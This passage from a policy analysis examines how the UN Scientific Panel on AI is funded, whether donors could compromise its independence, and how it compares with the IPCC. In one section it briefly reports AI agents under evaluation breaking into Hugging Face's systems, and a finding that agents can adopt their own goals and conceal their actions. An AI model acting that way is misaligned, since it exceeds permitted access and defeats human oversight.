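Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue has its own joint secretariat, and its costs are even harder to trace than the Panel's. The UN expected more than 30 Panel members to attend. At the price used above, their travel would have cost about $98,000, though trips from within Europe would have cost less. Public sources do not show who paid for the travel or for the rooms, interpreters and staff. The organisers may have saved money by holding the Dialogue in the same week as AI for Good, a yearly ITU summit in Geneva.

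Three months before the Dialogue, travel support for developing countries still depended on fundraising. In a report current to April 2026, the Digital Cooperation Fund said it was raising money to bring "a limited number of eligible candidates" to the event. It did not give a target or the amount raised so far. The fund's terms of reference include an "inclusive participation" theme for this purpose, but that theme is not among the five funding windows in the annual report, and the fund describes the travel support under AI governance instead.

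It is not publicly known whether anyone travelled to Geneva with this support. A list of participants would not settle the question, because a delegate from a poor country may have come at their own government's expense or already been posted to Geneva. The fund would have to publish how many people it supported and where they came from.

### What the accounts can show

Some of the missing amounts may become public in 2027. The trust fund office published its last two sets of yearly accounts in May, and they list each donor's payments to the cent. If it does so again, any 2026 payments to the fund from Germany, Japan, Spain or the Omidyar Network Fund will appear around the time of the second Dialogue. No further contribution to the Panel appears to have been announced between July and early December 2026.

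The accounts will not include gifts made outside the fund, which ODET does receive. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which is not among the fund's twelve donors, lists a $1 million grant for ODET in 2025 on its *Our Grants* page, "to develop institutional blueprints for AI centres". The grant was not for the Panel, but the foundation published its amount, year and purpose, which is more than the Panel Secretariat has disclosed about any of its four donors.

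In-kind help is harder to record than cash. A parliament that lends a room may never price it, and an agency that lends a rapporteur keeps paying their salary from its own budget. A list of cash gifts would therefore understate the resources the Panel used, and could make donors of money look more important than donors of staff.

Each donor to the fund signs an agreement with the trust fund office, and any earmark should appear there or in related correspondence. Publishing those agreements would show what a donor had formally asked for, but not whether the Panel's members or staff had the donor in mind when they chose a subject or softened a sentence.

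## Does voluntary funding threaten the Panel's independence?

Voluntary funding could influence the Panel in three ways. A donor could press for a particular finding. A donor could also pay for staff, travel or meetings on one subject, so that the Panel covers it more thoroughly than others. Or officials who need future donations may steer members away from anything that could put donors off, even if no donor has asked them to. Each possibility calls for different evidence and a different remedy. For example, a rule against taking instructions would not prevent the third, because it involves no instructions from donors.

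### Pressure on the findings

Three weeks after the Assembly created the Panel, Chatham House reported that some experts doubted whether bodies that relied on direct gifts could last, or stay free of "political and corporate influence". The warning about corporate influence has not come true so far, because none of the four named donors is a company. The closest to one is the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, describe as "rooted in technology-sector wealth". Companies may still give under paragraph 11. The warning about political influence is harder to dismiss, because the other three donors are governments.

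Omidyar Network has its own views on AI governance. Anamitra Deb, its managing director of responsible tech, co-wrote *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*. A foundation that wants such an institution has a reason to support the Panel whatever the Panel finds, which helps explain the gift. But such a donor probably also has opinions about what the Panel should do.

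Donor pressure might show in how the Panel treats matters in which its donors have a stake. Germany and Spain belong to the European Union, which has its own AI Act. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticise the Panel for dwelling on the inadequacy of governance frameworks instead of building on rules already in operation, and their first example of such rules is the AI Act. If Germany and Spain wanted favourable treatment in return for their help, they did not get it here. This is only one theme in one report, and governments do not always defend their own laws, but it is some evidence against donor control.

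The Umeå researchers do not allege such control, and write that the missing amounts and conditions are "not evidence of capture". They object that naming donors does nothing to manage the donors' influence, and that the public has to take the Panel's independence on trust. The Panel states in its disclaimer that it "exercised full discretion" over the report's content, but outsiders have only its word for this. It also describes the report as a broad consensus in which no member is expected to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell who disagreed or why.

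Industry can influence the Panel's work more directly through evidence and membership than through donations. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel's claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, although the Panel itself warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. According to Oweke, industry funds much of AI research, and four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Unlike donors, those four help write the report. Funding the Panel differently would not change the evidence it uses or who its members are.

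### Pressure on the choice of subjects

A donor could influence the Panel's agenda without editing its report. Spain, a donor, hosted the Madrid meeting where members planned the report, which gave it visibility and some access at an important moment. Hosts of international meetings usually get both, and hosting does not show that Spain influenced the outline.

Lent staff may affect the Panel's independence more than a borrowed room does. The nine rapporteurs came from five UN bodies, each with its own mandate, and a body that lends three people may see its field covered more fully than one that lends none. The United Nations says that the Secretariat gives substantive support "as requested by the Panel", which leaves members to decide what support they want. But the Panel's list of rapporteurs does not show which working group each person served, so outsiders cannot compare the help each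 group received with what it produced.

Tucker and colleagues think the Panel gives prominence to frontier AI (the most capable models) and catastrophic risk, and much less attention to the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want to know how the Panel ranked its subjects. The Panel's membership explains the imbalance at least as well as its funding does, since there is no sign that any of the four donors asked for a focus on frontier AI.

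The Panel's first thematic brief supports the same conclusion. Published on 21 September 2026, it covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The donors whom the Panel Secretariat thanked on 1 July could hardly have had that subject in mind when they gave money.

Later briefs are more exposed to this kind of influence. Child safety and the environment are both possible subjects, and a gift earmarked for one could bring it forward while the other waits for staff. Oweke notes that briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. A brief funded by a single donor would therefore also be less closely reviewed.

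### Caution among officials who raise money

Oweke's account of UN bodies that compete for donations and give self-serving advice applies most directly to the Panel Secretariat. The Panel is unusually dependent on advice about procedure because it has to write its own procedures. Governments wrote those of the UN's climate panel and biodiversity platform, including their conflict-of-interest policies. Most of the AI Panel's members are also new to UN politics and procedure, so they might not recognise slanted advice. However, Oweke describes only an incentive to give such advice, and gives no example of an official misleading the Panel.

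ODET has the strongest reason for caution, because its head coordinates the Panel Secretariat and also chairs the committee that allocates the trust fund's money. Yet the Panel's public statements have not been timid. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its press release for the September brief, the Panel attributes the incident in part to neglect of basic cybersecurity practices and finds that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. It adds that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. The brief names OpenAI in its title, and the Panel released an unedited advance version as world leaders gathered in New York, when it was more likely to cause offence.

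This is good evidence that the prospect of corporate donations has not silenced the Panel. It is weaker evidence about caution in general, because OpenAI was not among the named donors and the Panel had no gift from it to lose. Criticizing a policy in Germany, Japan or Spain would be a harder test, as would publishing a finding that embarrassed the UN. Caution may also leave no trace in a published text, for example if an official talks members out of covering a subject before drafting begins.

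### What the safeguards cover

The Panel has several protections, but states and UN officials designed most of them for its members and staff.

| Safeguard | Who is bound | Effect on donors |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of financial, professional and personal interests | The 40 members | Covers a donor only if a member has a tie to it |
| Promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source | The 40 members | Members may not follow a donor's instructions, but a donor may still attach terms to a gift |
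| Editors answer to the Panel on substance | Three editors | Limits the influence of the office that raises the money |
| No UN review or approval of findings | The UN | Removes one route by which officials could protect a donor |
| Contributions "made public" | Nobody in particular | Has produced four names and no amounts |

The promise not to take instructions comes with the members' status as UN experts on mission, a legal category for people who work for the UN without being its employees. UN regulations also govern their conduct and accountability. The promise is the firmest of the five protections, and it covers instructions from anyone, including donors. It does not prevent a donor from earmarking money for a brief on child safety, for example, because doing so does not instruct any member.

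Tucker and colleagues from Umeå also call it unclear whether governments filter the Panel's reports. The rule on UN review partly answers this, and the resolution gives governments no vote on the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended that an advisory council review the annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. States created no such council, so the Panel's text faces fewer formal checks than that plan envisaged. This frees the Panel from one kind of pressure but makes its reports depend more on the members' own methods.

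Disclosure by members also has a gap, since Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of interest. They compare this with practice at three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN's *Panel Members* page does publish biographies, which list, for example, Yoshua Bengio's posts at the University of Montreal, Mila and LawZero, but a list of posts does not replace a declaration of grants, shares and fees.

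This gap makes the most serious public allegation hard to assess. On 25 September 2026, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation titled *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed alleges that the Panel has "close ties" to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The full headline refers to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

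That description could fit a donor to the Panel who has also invested in an AI company, or a funder of an AI company who also supports an institute where a Panel member works. The resolution would require the member to declare the tie in the second case, but no rule requires the donor to declare anything in the first. An acknowledged conflict of interest does not necessarily mean a finding is biased, since people usually declare conflicts so that they can be managed, for instance by keeping the member out of a discussion. The allegation is a strong reason to publish the declarations, but by itself it does not show that anyone altered the Panel's conclusions, and the brief that criticised practices around OpenAI's agents had come out four days earlier.

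### Published terms, pooled money and a firewall

Tucker and colleagues make five proposals. Under three of them, the Panel would publish its method for reaching conclusions, records of its deliberations, and its disagreements. The other two concern money and depend on member states and the UN Secretariat. The researchers want the UN to publish the amounts and conditions of all gifts and to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for when members must step aside. They also want the UN to pool or ring-fence contributions instead of accepting earmarked national donations, and to keep the Panel's scientific work strictly separate from ODET, which has its own policy aims.

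Publishing donors' conditions would be the easiest of these measures. The UN already holds the donor agreements for money in its trust fund, and news outlets routinely make similar disclosures. Tech Policy Press, which published the Umeå article, disclosed that it has received grants from Omidyar Network. Publishing the conditions would help most against donor pressure over the choice of subjects, since readers could see which brief a donor had paid for. It would do little about officials' caution, which can arise even when donors set no conditions.

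Pooling donations would break the link between a government's gift and a particular piece of work. But if all the Panel's donors paid into the Digital Cooperation Fund without earmarks, ODET would have more say over the Panel's money, which would weaken the firewall. The pooled money would therefore need to go into a separate account for the Panel, managed by someone other than ODET.

Even if donations are pooled, a large donor could threaten to stop giving. If Omidyar Network's additional $400,000 was meant for the Panel, it would give the donor as much influence inside a pool as outside one. A pool protects the Panel best when many donors each give a modest share. It also can't include in-kind help, such as a meeting room or a rapporteur on loan, and some governments may give less if they can't point to what they paid for.

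The arrangement for the three editors from the UN University already provides part of the firewall. In December 2025, the United Nations University (2025) recommended that scientific consensus bodies keep their independence and draw on private-sector knowledge without creating conflicts of interest. Extending the editors' arrangement to the rapporteurs would be a smaller step than moving the whole secretariat, but the members would still depend on ODET's success in raising money.

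### How comparable bodies are paid for

Voluntary funding is normal for scientific panels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which commentators most often compare to the AI Panel, has an annual budget of about $9 million from voluntary government contributions, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. That is about 13 times the minimal estimate for the AI Panel. Most of the IPCC's budget helps representatives of developing countries and former communist economies attend meetings.

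In-kind help is normal too. In its budget paper, the IPCC (2025) thanks governments that host its meetings and make experts available, and lists Germany and Spain among four countries that support its data centre in kind. The paper also has a section on the trust fund's income and expenditure. The AI Panel has no equivalent.

The IPCC's finances have deteriorated. The IPCC (2026) reported that it received 3.8 million Swiss francs in 2025 and spent 6.9 million, so contributions covered 55 per cent of its costs. The cash in its trust fund fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million. In January 2026 President Trump withdrew the United States from the IPCC and 65 other international bodies, according to the Irish news site Gript. By the spring the trust fund had lost roughly 30 per cent of its value over several years, partly because American money had stopped. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, still expected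 to have enough for the reports planned through 2029, except in some worst cases. He told Inside Climate News that he had no "existential angst" about it "at the moment".

The rest of the year was more difficult:

- In June, an IPCC representative told delegates in Bonn that only 19 per cent of the approved 2026 budget had arrived, the Pacific news agency PINA reported.
- In October, Skea suspended a session in Addis Ababa with both the work plan and the trust fund budget unresolved, according to Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.
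- In November, scientists working on the next reports warned of a funding crunch in an open letter, as described by Berwyn (2026), in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*.
- In early December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027, though only a partial one, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They put off the dispute over when the reports should appear.

The IPCC could absorb the loss of a large donor because its cash at the start of 2026 would have covered about two years of spending at the 2025 rate. The AI Panel has no published reserve, so a similar loss could stop its work much sooner.

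The loss of American money threatened the IPCC's ability to finish its reports, but it is not evidence that donors distorted the science. Tucker and colleagues argue that the IPCC's most serious independence problem is that governments approve its summaries line by line. In the timetable dispute, which is also political, governments disagree over whether all three main reports should be ready in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Because the same governments approve the work plan and the budget, they can delay both. Governments cannot do this to the AI Panel because it has no budget for them to approve.

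The biodiversity platform, IPBES, has a similar structure of government oversight and also relies on a trust fund of voluntary contributions. By contrast, the British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a separate review of AI research that Bengio chairs, after hosting an AI summit in 2023, and provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. With one committed sponsor, the project doesn't need a yearly search for donors, but it is tied to the priorities of one government. The AI Panel's funding is more diverse, with support from three governments, a foundation and several UN bodies.

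### Would compulsory dues be safer?

Funding the Panel from UN members' dues would remove some of these risks. A state cannot earmark its dues for a brief it favours, and officials with permanent posts do not have to seek money from donors to keep them. No single payer would dominate either. The United States owes the largest share of the UN's programme budget, at 22 per cent, far less than the share of the Panel's funding that one foundation may have provided.

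But a compulsory scale does not guarantee payment. Governments contribute to the core budget of the UN climate convention's secretariat by agreed shares, and the United States has the largest, also 22 per cent. When Trump halted international climate funding, Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of the American businessman Michael Bloomberg, pledged to fill the gap, according to Outlook Business' *UN Climate Body Budget Gets 10% Hike at Bonn Climate Talks*. The secretariat thus ended up with a private donor despite its assigned government shares. The UN's own cash shortage has had a similar effect on the Panel.

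Dues would also give a different group of interested parties power over the Panel. The Panel notes in its report that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models. Both governments would have a say each year over the Panel's staff and travel in the Fifth Committee, and the United States has already voted against the appointment of the Panel's members. States can make cuts without explaining them, as they did when they removed an ODET post from the 2026 budget. A government that disliked the Panel's findings could therefore ask for savings without revealing its motive.

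Combining UN dues with voluntary gifts would limit both dangers. Paying two officers from dues would cost about $440,000 a year at the UN's rate for Geneva, and would keep a basic secretariat running if a donor left. Pooled gifts could then pay for travel, translation and extra briefs, which the Panel could postpone if donations fell short. However, states would have to accept a new expense in a shrinking budget, and the Panel would still need donors for its meetings.

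The experience of the IPCC and the climate convention helps show how a body runs out of money and who steps in, but not whether a donor has changed what a panel writes. A report made cautious by donor pressure may read the same as one written freely. To tell them apart, outsiders would need the donor agreements, the drafts and the members' comments on them, and the UN has not published these for the Panel's first report.
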